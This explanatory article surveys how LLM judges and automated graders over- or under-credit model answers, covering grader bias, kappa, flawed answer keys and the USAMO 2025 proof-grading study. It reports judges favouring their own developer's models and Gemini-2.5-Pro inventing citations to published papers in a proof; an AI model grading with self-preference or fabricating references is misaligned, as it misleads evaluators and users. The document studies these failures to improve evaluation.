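# Mis-scoring by LLM Judges and Automated Graders of Frontier Model Outputs

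## How model answers are graded and how grades go wrong

Developers and outside evaluators compare large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Multiple-choice answers are trivial to mark, but frontier models, the most capable at any given time, now write mathematical proofs, legal opinions, medical advice and working software, and a single benchmark run can yield thousands of such answers. Having qualified people mark them is slow and expensive, which the research institute RAND describes as the constraint on evaluating language models at scale. Evaluators therefore leave much of the marking to automated graders, which assign scores without a person. An automated grader can be a script that compares the answer with a key, a set of software tests,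 or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score other models' answers or choose between them.

A score produced this way depends on how good the answers were and how well the grader marked them. A grader over-credits an answer when it gives more credit than qualified people would, and under-credits it when it gives less. Readers cannot detect either error from the headline percentage. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent what models can do, and that the error then carries over into safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and research priorities.

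### Ways of scoring an answer

The simplest grader compares the model's final answer with a key. This works for a letter or a whole number, but accuracy drops quickly for other kinds of answers because a correct answer can be written in many forms. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) compared graders on four collections of answers already labelled correct or incorrect. Exact text matching agreed with the labels 57.4% of the time on average. Math-Verify, a rule-based library that parses formulas and tests whether two expressions are equal, reached 65.8%, and the language model GPT-5.4-mini, given the same reference answers and asked for a verdict, reached 91.0%. Some of the remaining disagreements depend on what the question asks for, which better parsing can't settle. For example, giving 1 + 3.14 for 1 + π is wrong in an exact computation but acceptable in an applied problem that expects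 rounding.

Code can instead be checked by running it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from a public software project and then runs the project's tests on the model's solution. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. Such checks are fast and reproducible, but they can wrongly fail a model that solves the problem in a way nobody foresaw. In a simulated airline-booking task, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, but the automatic check recorded a failure.

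Evaluators usually grade free text with an LLM judge, which marks the answer against either a reference solution (a correct answer shown for comparison) or a rubric (a written list of what earns or loses points). In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), the judge receives the task, the answer and the list of criteria, and returns a yes or no for each criterion. The paper also collected human marks on answers to 500 general and 500 expert-level prompts and compared several LLM judges with them. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judges averaged 0.811 on the general prompts and 0.768 on the expert-level ones, for which human graders are also hardest to find.

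An evaluator can also show the judge two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The result is a win rate. This method needs no answer key, but it only ranks the two answers, and both could be wrong. It can also be skewed by length bias (a preference for the longer of two equally good answers) and self-preference (a judge's tendency to overrate its own or its developer's outputs).

Evaluators check all of these methods against the judgment of human experts. Anthropic advises using software checks where possible and LLM judges where necessary, and reserving people for validating the judges.

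### One call to an LLM judge

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on South Korean fire-safety law. The researchers collected 876 questions that people had sent to the National Fire Agency through a government petition portal, along with the agency's official answers. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge the models' replies.

The judge prompt tells GPT-4o that it is an expert grader and gives it the question, the agency's official answer and the model's answer. GPT-4o must return a single character, with no explanation: 1 if the model's answer is factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the official answer, and 0 otherwise. The prompt contains no statutes, so the judge can compare the two answers but cannot look up the law. The benchmark score is the average of the 1s and 0s over all questions. GPT-4o scored 58.97% when it answered with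 the relevant statutes in its prompt, which means that, as judge, it gave a 1 to about 59 of every 100 of its own answers.

Changing the question a judge is asked can change the conclusion. Chae and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between each model's answer and the official one. When they gave the relevant statutes to a smaller model, Exaone 3.5-7.8B, its score under the 1-or-0 prompt rose from 13.96% to 47.29%, but its win rate against the official answers fell from 15.10% to 13.53%. Judged by win rate alone, the statutes appeared not to help.

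Other evaluators ask the judge for much more than a digit. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4-mini to mark German law exams. The judge receives the case, the reference solution and the candidate's solution, always in that order, and scores ten dimensions such as issue identification and legal grounding. The scores add up to a mark out of 100, with 50 as a pass, which a table converts to the 18-point German grade. If the judge's output does not fit the required format, the software prompts it again, and Nagl and colleagues report any output that stays unreadable as an evaluation failure. Silently scoring such output as zero would under-credit the model for the judge's error.

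A judge can also return different verdicts when the same call is repeated. *Rubricon* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini eight times over the same answers and criteria, and its verdicts agreed on 97.2% of the criteria. That is stable enough for most purposes, but a one-point difference between two models could still come from the judge alone.

### Measuring the error

In grader validation, evaluators check how far a judge can be trusted by having qualified people mark some of the same answers and comparing the two sets of verdicts. Chae and colleagues did this for GPT-4o's answers. Two of them marked the answers with the official answers and the relevant legal documents at hand, and their verdicts compared with the judge's as follows.

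| | Humans accept | Humans reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Judge rejects | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The judge and the humans both accepted 61.2% of the answers and both rejected 27.1%, so they agreed on 88.3%, which Chae and colleagues call high. Yet the judge marked 62.1% of the answers correct, while the humans marked 72.0% correct. The difference, −9.9 percentage points, is the grader bias, which is the grader's average score minus the human average on the same answers. The bias is this large because in nearly all the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that the humans accepted. There were twelve such answers for every one that only the judge accepted.

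The judge's false rejection rate is the share of human-accepted answers that it rejects, here 10.8 out of 72.0, or 15.0%. Its false acceptance rate is the share of human-rejected answers that it accepts, here 0.9 out of 28.0, or 3.2%. So a score of 1 from this judge is good evidence that an answer is right, but a 0 is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

The bias also depends on how good the tested model is. If *p* is the share of answers that deserve acceptance, the judge will report

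*p* × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − *p*) × false acceptance rate.

With *p* at 72% this gives back the 62.1%. Suppose now that the same judge, with the same two error rates, marked a weak model that answers only 20% of questions correctly. It would report 19.6%, almost exactly right. The better model loses ten points, the weaker one less than half a point, and a true gap of 52 points shrinks to about 42.5. A judge that someone has validated on a weak model's answers can therefore look accurate and still understate a strong one. (A sample of human grades can also be used to correct the reported score.)

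Raw agreement has another weakness, which is that some of it is luck. If experts accept 90% of answers, a grader that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time and has told us nothing. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. The formula, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives it, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is the agreement two graders would reach if each kept its own overall acceptance rate but assigned verdicts at random. For the fire-safety answers, it is 0.621 × 0.720 for joint acceptance plus 0.379 × 0.280 for joint rejection, or about 0.553. Kappa is then (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74. The grader that accepts everything has a kappa of zero.

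When grades are on a scale, plain kappa counts a one-point disagreement the same as a six-point one. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore uses it for the only one of its three scores that is graded in levels.

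A kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. The fire-safety judge falls well inside that range but is still ten points off on the score. Kappa ignores the direction of errors, so the bias should be reported with it. The bias alone is not enough either. In the German law exams, the judge's marks were on average 0.01 points out of 100 away from the human reviewers' mean, but on a typical single exam the judge was off by 10.8 points. Its kappa for pass or fail was 0.60. Such a judge may be adequate for averaging over many exams from one model, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a particular exam passed.

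### Wrong keys and crashed runs

A grader that faithfully compares answers with a wrong answer key will also mark correct answers wrong, and a better grader would not help. For *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. They confirmed 668 items as they stood, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the checked version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items where the original question or answer had been wrong. The reviewers used frontier models' own attempts to help spot suspect items, which could tilt the repairs towards answers that models give, although experts made the final decisions.

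An easy way to look for wrong answer keys is to recheck the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test of statistical reasoning, went back to the original exam for every multiple-choice question that no more than one model had answered "correctly". Two keys were wrong, both in a high-school exam. The other questions were hard, depended on an image, or referred to another question that the models had not been given. Anthropic gives similar advice for agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools: if a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than the model is to be incapable.

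Defects in the tasks themselves can also cause wrong scores, sometimes by keeping runs from finishing properly. Terminal-Bench sets agents tasks at a computer's command line and checks the results with software tests. In its notes on version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) reported fixing 28 of the 89 tasks. In nine, software or data that the task fetched from the internet had changed since the benchmark was built. Eight had time or hardware limits too tight for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Others had tests that did not match the instructions, such as expecting a different database language from the one the task asked for. Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the fixes raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents and left their ranking nearly unchanged. The defects therefore mostly affected absolute scores, which are what matter to someone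 asking whether a model can do a job at all.

The remedies also differ. Under the versioning rule that Terminal-Bench adopted with version 4.0, a change to the task or its environment requires running the models again, while a repaired test or judge requires only regrading the stored answers. Someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what a model did, to tell the faults apart, because a wrong answer, a rejected good answer and a timeout can all appear as a zero in the results.

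### Human graders disagree too

The error measures above all treat the human grade as correct, but human graders also disagree with each other. Three reviewers marked each German law exam in the validation set without knowing who or what had written it, and their highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. Nagl and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked 15 beginners' exams, and the average range per exam was 6.47 points on the 18-point scale. In *PRBench* (2025), which grades high-stakes professional reasoning by rubric, agreement between two experts had a kappa of 0.589, about the same as the 0.60 between the better LLM judges and the experts.

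The fire-safety verdicts look more reliable, with a kappa of 0.88 between the two human raters. But the raters were benchmark authors, not fire-safety officers, and some of their verdicts are debatable. One question asked whether any parts of a vehicle ramp open to the outside air can do without fire detectors. The agency replied that the place may fall under an exemption for spots where outside air flows through, and advised consulting the local fire station. The model listed the exemptions in the technical standard, including the right one. The judge rejected this answer and the humans accepted it, so it counts as under-credit. A strict examiner could still side with the judge, since the list also includes bathrooms and places with corrosive gas. Chae and colleagues print only one over-credited answer, and their commentary defends the advice in it that their human raters had marked as wrong.

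Evaluators deal with this by measuring inter-rater agreement, which is how closely human graders agree with one another, and using it as the ceiling for the judge. This is sensible, but agreement doesn't show whether the judge's errors lean in one direction. Disagreements between people that go both ways tend to average out over hundreds of answers, whereas a judge that leans one way shifts the whole score, and this can happen even when its kappa is respectable. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), which uses questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two human reviewers agreed with each other at 0.82, and the judge agreed with them at 0.69 and 0.64. The judge's main error was accepting answers the humans rejected, the opposite of the fire-safety judge's. *BLUEX v2* calls this the preferable direction for a benchmark meant for ranking, but that holds only if the judge is about equally lenient toward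 every model.

Agreement figures also depend on how agreement is counted. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.92 between its judge and a human rater, but it counted ambiguous cases, where a judge is most likely to go wrong, as agreement with the judge.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends in *Best Practice* (2026) that evaluators validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. The sample has to be representative in who wrote the answers, too. In the German exams, the judge's marks correlated with the human reviewers' at 0.76 on human-written solutions and 0.64 on model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge's grades were at least as close to the task author's as each of five reviewers' grades were. The judge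 passed against three of the five reviewers on the human-written solutions and against none on the model-written ones. The test has little statistical power with so few exams per reviewer, but the drop appeared with all six judges they tried.

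## USAMO 2025: model graders that credited failed proofs

The fire-safety judge was too strict by about ten points out of 100. In a spring 2025 test using the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), LLM judges were too lenient, and by a larger margin. The USAMO is the final round of the main American competition series for high-school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth 7 points, for a total of 42. They have to write proofs, so a correct final answer with an invalid argument can earn almost nothing.

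Models were already doing well at competitions that ask only for a number, such as the AIME, an earlier round in the same series as the USAMO. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro was scoring about as well on it as top human competitors. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) used the 2025 USAMO to test whether models could also write sound proofs. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, before solutions could enter the training data.

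### The experts and the LLM judges

Eleven models each made four attempts at each of the six problems, producing 264 proofs. Four experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7, with two experts assigned to each problem. For each problem, the experts had written a grading scheme that assigns points to particular steps. Problem 1 asks for a proof that certain numbers have only large digits when written in a certain base. Its scheme gives 1 point for a formula for each digit, 3 for rearranging the formula so that it is easy to bound, 2 for the bound itself, and 1 for finishing the proof correctly.

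The models that Petrov and colleagues added later were not fully anonymous to the experts. Knowing which model wrote a proof could slightly raise or lower its mark, but could hardly explain the differences described below, some of which exceed 20 points out of 42.

Petrov and colleagues then had OpenAI's o4-mini and o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 grade the proofs. These judges had much more help than the fire-safety judge. Each received the problem, the experts' grading scheme, a verified solution and a sample evaluation of that solution. It had to assign points for each category in the scheme and give a reason each time. The prompt also told it to make sure that every step of the proof was present and rigorous.

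Two weaknesses in the prompt might have made the judges more lenient. The sample evaluation was always of a correct solution, so the judge never saw an example of a failed proof. The required format also put the points before the reason, so the judge had to do any checking that affected the mark before it started writing its explanation. The comparison used one prompt design throughout, so it cannot show whether either weakness had this effect.

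### How far the scores moved

Averaged over the eleven models, the totals were as follows.

| Grader | Average score out of 42 | Share of the maximum | Grader bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.6 | 11% | |
| o4-mini | 9.4 | 22% | +4.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 17.5 | 42% | +12.9 |
| o3-mini | 18.7 | 45% | +14.1 |

The most accurate judge doubled the experts' average, and the other two roughly quadrupled it.

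The 308 contestants at the USAMO, one of the hardest high-school competitions in the United States, scored about 14.5 points on average, calculated from the counts of marks on each problem in *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad* by Bajnok, Berman and Treviño. The average model did better than that by o3-mini's or Claude 3.7's marks, but far worse by the experts' marks, which gave it about as many points for all six problems as the average contestant earned on Problem 1 alone. Different people marked the models and the students, so the comparison is approximate, but the gap is too large to be explained by small differences in strictness.

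Petrov and colleagues report over-crediting by a factor of up to 22. That figure comes from o3-mini's marks for its own proofs, which averaged 19.5 points against the experts' 0.9, a ratio of about 21.7. The ratio is large partly because 0.9 is close to zero. If the experts had awarded one more point on average, the factor would have fallen to about 10, although o3-mini's marks would have been almost as wrong. The difference in points, 18.6 out of 42, is a steadier measure.

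Self-preference does not explain most of this error, because the judge o3-mini also overscored another company's model. It gave 23.8 points to proofs by Alibaba's QwQ, while the experts gave them 1.2. This error is larger in points than the one behind the factor of 22, though the ratio is slightly smaller.

The ranking was also wrong. QwQ came first of the eleven models in o3-mini's marking, with 23.8 points, but the experts put it near the bottom and gave no model more than 12.6 points, or 30% of the marks. Subtracting o3-mini's average bias of 14.1 points would still leave QwQ with 9.7, eight times the experts' score.

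Almost all of these proofs were bad, so the study is a good test of whether LLM judges accept failed proofs but a poor test of whether they reject sound ones. Experts gave an average of 4.6 points out of 42, so a judge's average could be at most 4.6 points below theirs but more than 37 points above it.

The scores themselves are now out of date. According to the research group Epoch AI, no model did well on the 2025 USAMO at first, but Google's Deep Think later solved one of its harder problems. By the time of *RefGrader*, a later study of automated proof grading, leading models had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

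The published figures also changed as Petrov and colleagues added models and judges. Their first version, posted on 27 March 2025, used fewer LLM judges and reported a different maximum inflation factor, so numbers quoted from it do not match the ones above. In the 30 April version, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 25% and every other model scored less than 5%. In the eleven-model version, most models still score below 5%.

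### The tilt towards OpenAI's models

On average, o4-mini was the judge closest to the experts, but it favoured models made by its developer, OpenAI, by 41.3%.

Petrov and colleagues found this with a permutation test, which starts from the gap between the marks for OpenAI's models and the marks for all the others. Even a neutral judge would produce some gap, because the models differ from one another. To measure how big a gap chance alone produces, the test shuffles the labels "OpenAI" and "other" at random many times and recalculates the gap each time. If the judge's marks don't depend on who made a model, the real gap should be similar to the shuffled ones. A real gap larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones is evidence of bias.

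The direction of the tilt is more certain than its size. The appendix describes the calculation using the 95th percentile of the shuffled gaps. That percentile should be positive, since shuffled gaps fall about evenly on both sides of zero, yet one reported figure is −3.7%. The averages in the results give a raw gap of about 5.7 points under o4-mini, or about 60% of that judge's mean score rather than 41.3%. Eleven models is also a small sample for comparing developers, since one or two unusual models can change the result substantially.

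The test also does not show why the gap exists. o4-mini may respond to a familiar style of writing. Or models from one developer may make similar mistakes, and a judge from the same family may miss mistakes it would have made itself. The second problem would be harder to fix, because hiding the author's name or rewording the proof would not help.

Of the three judges, o4-mini was clearly the best for estimating how good models are at proofs overall. But its bias matters more than its average accuracy when deciding whether an OpenAI model is better than a competitor's.

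### A proof with a missing step

A failed proof that Claude 3.7 wrote for Problem 2 shows what a grader has to notice. The problem concerns a polynomial *P* of degree *n* with real coefficients, no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. The task is to prove that *P* has a nonreal root if, for some *k* smaller than *n*, every polynomial of degree *k* that divides *P* has at least one zero coefficient.

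The natural approach is to assume that all the roots are real and look for a contradiction. Any *k* of the roots give a divisor of degree *k*. For example, the roots 3 and 6 give (x − 3)(x − 6) = x² − 9x + 18. If some choice of *k* roots gives a divisor with no zero coefficient, the assumption is false and the proof is done.

Claude 3.7 fixed *k* − 1 of the roots and considered the candidates for the last one. There are always at least two, because *k* is smaller than *n*. Apart from plus and minus signs, the coefficients of the resulting divisor are

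σⱼ = Tⱼ + r × Tⱼ₋₁,

where r is the last root and the T's are the coefficients, again apart from signs, of the polynomial built from the fixed roots. Suppose that two different candidates for r both make the same coefficient σⱼ zero. Subtracting one equation from the other then gives Tⱼ₋₁ = 0. All of this is correct.

Petrov and colleagues rejected the next step. Claude 3.7 claimed that continuing in this way would make every T zero, which is impossible because T₀ is 1, and concluded that some choice of the last root must leave all the coefficients nonzero. But it had shown a result for a single index j and then claimed it for every index.

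A small example shows that the conclusion is false as well as unproved. Let *P* have the roots 3, 6, −9 and −2, let *k* be 3, and fix the roots 3 and 6. There are two candidates for the last root:

- −9 gives x³ − 63x + 162, which has no x² term.
- −2 gives x³ − 7x² + 36, which has no x term.

Both candidates fail, and the subtraction can't be applied because their zero coefficients are in different positions. The problem's statement is still true for this polynomial, since the roots 3, −9 and −2 give x³ + 8x² − 15x − 54, which has no zero coefficient. Finding that divisor requires changing one of the roots that Claude 3.7 had fixed.

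The argument has a gap even when the zeros do fall in the same place. The algebra then shows that two neighbouring T's are zero, and the proof wrongly concludes that the rest must be zero too. The polynomial x³ − 1 has two neighbouring zero coefficients, but its leading coefficient is 1. Two of its roots are not real, and the hard part of the problem is explaining why this pattern can't occur when all the roots are real and distinct.

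The olympiad coach Chen (2025) supplies both missing pieces in a correct solution in *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes*. Chen first reduces the problem to the case where *k* is *n* − 1, by picking any *k* + 1 of the roots and ignoring the rest. There are then *n* divisors, each leaving out one root. Suppose every divisor has a zero coefficient. The zero cannot be the first or last coefficient. That leaves only *n* − 2 places for *n* divisors, so two of them must have a zero in the same place, a fact Claude 3.7 needed but never established.

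The same subtraction now shows that the polynomial built from the remaining *n* − 2 roots has two neighbouring zero coefficients. To rule this out, Chen uses Rolle's theorem, which implies that between any two real roots of a polynomial, its derivative has a root. If a polynomial has only real and distinct roots, then so does each successive derivative. But differentiating enough times moves the two zero coefficients to the end of the polynomial, making it divisible by x². Zero is then a repeated root, which is a contradiction. Bajnok and colleagues reach the same contradiction with a longer argument that counts sign changes among the coefficients.

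Claude 3.7 had found the middle of a valid proof, with the right formula and the right subtraction, so a grader who looks for familiar steps will find several. To reject the proof, the grader has to notice that the text says "continuing this logic" where an argument is missing. People find the problem hard too. Of the 272 students who handed in an answer, 153 got no points and 44 got all seven. Petrov and colleagues print the passage as an example of a logical error but don't include the LLM judges' marks for it, so it illustrates the kind of fault the judges had to catch but doesn't show that any of them missed it.

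### What a grader would have to check

Other failed proofs need different kinds of checking, and a verified solution helps much more with some than with others. In Problem 3, contestants must determine which of two players, Alice or Bob, can always win a game. The correct answer is Alice, but o3-mini and most of the other models answered Bob. A judge that has the solution can catch this error just by comparing the two names.

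Arithmetic takes more work to check. Problem 5 asks which exponents make a certain sum divisible by *n* + 1 for every positive integer *n*. DeepSeek-R1 tested the exponent 4 with *n* = 7, calculated the sum as 1,894,391, and ruled the exponent out because that number is not divisible by 8. The correct sum is 3,395,016, which is divisible by 8, and every even exponent works. Comparing final answers would reveal that the solution was wrong, but a judge would have to redo the sum to find the error.

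Unstated assumptions are even harder to catch. In a geometry proof for Problem 4, o3-mini assumed, without saying so, that a point C lay outside a certain circle. C is inside the circle, since the problem asks for a proof that C is the midpoint of a chord. The error shows up only as a later step that depends on the assumption, so a judge has no false sentence to mark as wrong.

Gemini-2.5-Pro tended to make up references. Its argument for Problem 6 relied on a lemma that it called a known result and attributed to published papers, one of which had an emoji in its title. Experts can recognise a fake citation or look it up, but an LLM judge that has only the problem, the grading scheme and one solution has to decide whether to trust the lemma. If it does, most of the proof follows without further argument.

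These examples are consistent with the judges' over-crediting but don't explain it. Petrov and colleagues measured the scores, the ranking and the tilt towards OpenAI's models, but they only hypothesize about the causes. They suggest that the way a proof was presented, simply or chaotically, influenced the judges.

Some of the proofs were chaotic. On Problem 6, Google's Flash-Thinking started with one method, switched to another, returned to the first, and wrote that further investigation was needed. It then gave its final answer as "Yes", although the problem asked for a proof. A total score cannot show whether a judge gives such a text too much credit because of the mess or because it mentions a relevant theorem. A direct test would be to rewrite one flawed proof in several styles, without changing the mathematics, and have the judge grade each version.

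Partial credit is another possible cause, and the students' marks give some reason to suspect it. Human olympiad graders rarely give middling marks. Of the 1,533 answers students submitted at the 2025 USAMO, only 26 (1.7%) received 3 or 4 points out of 7. A proof that essentially works loses a point or two for blemishes, and one that doesn't work gets a point or two for a useful start. As a judge, o3-mini gave an average of about 3.1 points per problem. That average could come from a mixture of zeros and sevens, which would mean the judge scored failed proofs as complete, or from many threes and fours, which would mean it gave credit for each step that resembled an item in the marking scheme. A judge that misses the broken step needs to get better at mathematics, while one that detects it and still awards half marks needs a stricter scheme.

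## How well newer models grade proofs

The judges in the USAMO 2025 test were models from early 2025, and nearly every proof they marked had failed. Later that year, several of the same researchers ran a much larger test, in which the best judge agreed with experts almost as often as experts agreed with each other. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) collected 5,062 proofs that six language models had written for 1,010 competition problems. Thirteen graders, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or finalists in their countries' selection for it, marked each proof as correct or incorrect and accepted 43% of them.

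The researchers then set aside 292 proofs, of which human graders had accepted 36%, and asked LLM judges to accept or reject each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of them, or 90.8% with a majority vote over five verdicts per proof. o4-mini, the most accurate judge in the USAMO test, reached 83.8%. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.6% and GPT-4.1 reached 61.4%, worse than the 64% a grader would get by rejecting every proof.

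### The human baseline

Dekoninck and colleagues compare these figures with a human baseline of 90.4%. It comes from the tenth of the whole corpus that two people graded, not from the 292 test proofs, and it is the share of proofs on which the two agreed. That makes it a measure of inter-rater agreement, and a single grader is right more often than that. If each grader errs independently with probability *p*, two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong:

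(1 − *p*)² + *p*² = 0.904.

This gives a *p* of about 5%. By the same arithmetic, a judge that matches such labels 89.3% of the time is wrong about 6% of the time, which would make GPT-5 slightly less reliable than one former olympiad contestant.

The independence assumption is doubtful, though. When two graders disagreed, it was usually because one of them had overlooked an error in the proof. If an LLM judge tends to overlook the same errors as a grader, both accept the bad proof and the test counts this as a success. After the first several hundred proofs, the graders also saw o4-mini's list of possible problems with each proof, without a verdict. The graders and o4-mini agreed about as often after this change as before, so the lists probably didn't sway the graders much. That check can't detect errors that neither the graders nor o4-mini noticed.

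Some of the agreement between models and human graders may not require any mathematics. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, an NVIDIA-led study, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier on numerical summaries of the problems and proofs. It matched 75.3% of the human verdicts, beating Claude Sonnet 4. They also tried a rule that rejects any proof whose problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts the rest only if they contain a row of three hyphens. It scored 65.1%, about a point better than rejecting everything and enough to beat GPT-4.1. The rule works because models write poor geometry proofs, and because OpenAI's models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. GPT-5's 14-point lead over the classifier must have another source, but some of any judge's score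 on this set could come from recognising what a successful proof usually looks like.

The corpus also supports one suspicion from the USAMO test, that a judge may miss the mistakes it would make itself. OpenAI's o3 gave the right verdict on 76.9% of its own proofs and on 85% to 88% of those by three other models. Gemini-2.5-Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate on their own work, but Alibaba's Qwen3, the fourth model Dekoninck and colleagues tested this way, was not.

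### Rubrics and reference solutions

Accepting or rejecting a proof is easier than giving it the right number of points. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) studied the harder task in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, using ProofBench, a set of 435 model-written proofs for 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked a proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. Six LLM judges then graded the proofs with a reference solution, a problem-specific rubric, both, or neither. The table shows each judge's bias in points out of 7.

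| Judge | Neither | Reference solution | Rubric | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Every judge was too generous when it had neither a rubric nor a reference solution. A rubric reduced this generosity much more than a reference solution did. Providing both made all six judges more generous than the rubric alone did, and only o3's marks moved closer to the experts' (its average error fell from 1.07 points to 0.96). Perhaps a judge that has just read the correct argument is more likely to credit the proof it is grading with steps that aren't there.

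A rubric helps because it directs the judge to particular steps. The rubric for Problem 2 of USAMO 2025 gives two of the seven points for proving that two of the divisors must have a zero coefficient in the same position, which Claude 3.7 never established. A judge with the rubric can check for that fact instead of having to work out which fact is missing.

But a rubric also shows the judge how the experts divide up the points. The experts in ProofBench graded with the same rubrics, which Gemini-2.5-Pro had drafted, so a judge given one will agree with them more closely even if it finds no more errors. The results for accepting and rejecting proofs suggest that this explains much of the gain. When Dekoninck and colleagues added a reference solution, GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and no judge's accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount. Mahdavi and colleagues also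 found that neither a solution nor a rubric substantially improved the judging of whole proofs.

Most of the improvement since the USAMO test comes from using a better model. In the table, o4-mini overscored by 0.76 points per problem when given both a rubric and a solution, which comes to 4.6 points over six problems. It had overscored the USAMO proofs by 4.8 points, so it was about as lenient on a new set of proofs with a different prompt. GPT-5's bias of 0.30 points per problem would come to 1.8 points over six problems.

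*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two graders built from Gemini 2.5 Pro. The first only compares short final answers with a key. It accepted one of the 275 answers that people had rejected and rejected eight of the 525 that they had accepted. The second marks whole proofs using a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its marks correlated highly with those of experts, but the researchers still used human marks for all their main results on proofs because they did not consider the grader a perfect substitute.

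Luong and colleagues also released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 solutions with expert marks, for testing other graders. They chose roughly equal numbers of correct, almost correct, partly correct and incorrect solutions, which stops a grader from scoring well by rejecting everything. About half the solutions are therefore right or nearly right, a much larger share than models usually achieve on problems at the edge of their ability.

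### When almost every proof is wrong

GPT-5 was a much less useful judge at that edge. In November 2025, Mahdavi and colleagues wanted to compare ways to get better proofs from GPT-OSS, a weaker OpenAI model. They had GPT-5 grade 24 of its proofs for each of Problems 5 and 6 of USAMO 2025. All 48 contained critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven. It did no better with a reference solution or a majority vote over five attempts. Voting can only cancel errors that vary between attempts, so GPT-5 was probably missing the same flaws each time.

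GPT-5 graded 41 of the 48 proofs correctly, or 85.4% (the paper prints 87.2%), only four points below its accuracy in the Open Proof Corpus. But in all seven of its errors, it accepted a wrong proof from GPT-OSS, which had not solved any of these problems.

The two results are compatible because a single pair of error rates fits both tests. Suppose that GPT-5 accepted wrong proofs in the Open Proof Corpus at the same rate as in the other test, 7 in 48 (14.6%). About 187 of the 292 proofs were wrong, so it would have accepted about 27 of them. It made about 31 errors in total, which leaves about four among the 105 correct proofs, a false rejection rate of about 4%. The usefulness of the verdicts depends on how many of the proofs are correct.

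| Proofs that are correct | Proofs the judge accepts | Accepted proofs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 44% | 79% |
| 10% | 23% | 42% |
| 2% | 16% | 12% |
| 0% | 15% | 0% |

When 36% of the proofs are correct, most of the proofs the judge accepts are correct too, but when only 2% are correct, seven out of eight accepted proofs are wrong and the judge's pass rate is eight times the true success rate. This inflation matters most for problems that models have only just begun to solve, where a handful of accepted proofs can look like a breakthrough.

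Seven false acceptances out of 48 is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 27%. The proofs also covered just two problems. Some of the methods under test generated many proofs and kept the one that GPT-OSS, acting as a judge, ranked highest. These proofs had already done well with one language model, so another may be more likely to accept them than ordinary failed proofs. The same thing could happen whenever developers use one judge to pick a model's best answer and a similar judge to score it.

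The error rates also depend heavily on the prompt, so an accuracy figure for GPT-5 as a judge applies only to the instructions it was given. Mahdavi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3-30B, grade a set of mostly incorrect proofs from 2025 competitions using different prompts. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it accepted were correct.

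### University-level proofs

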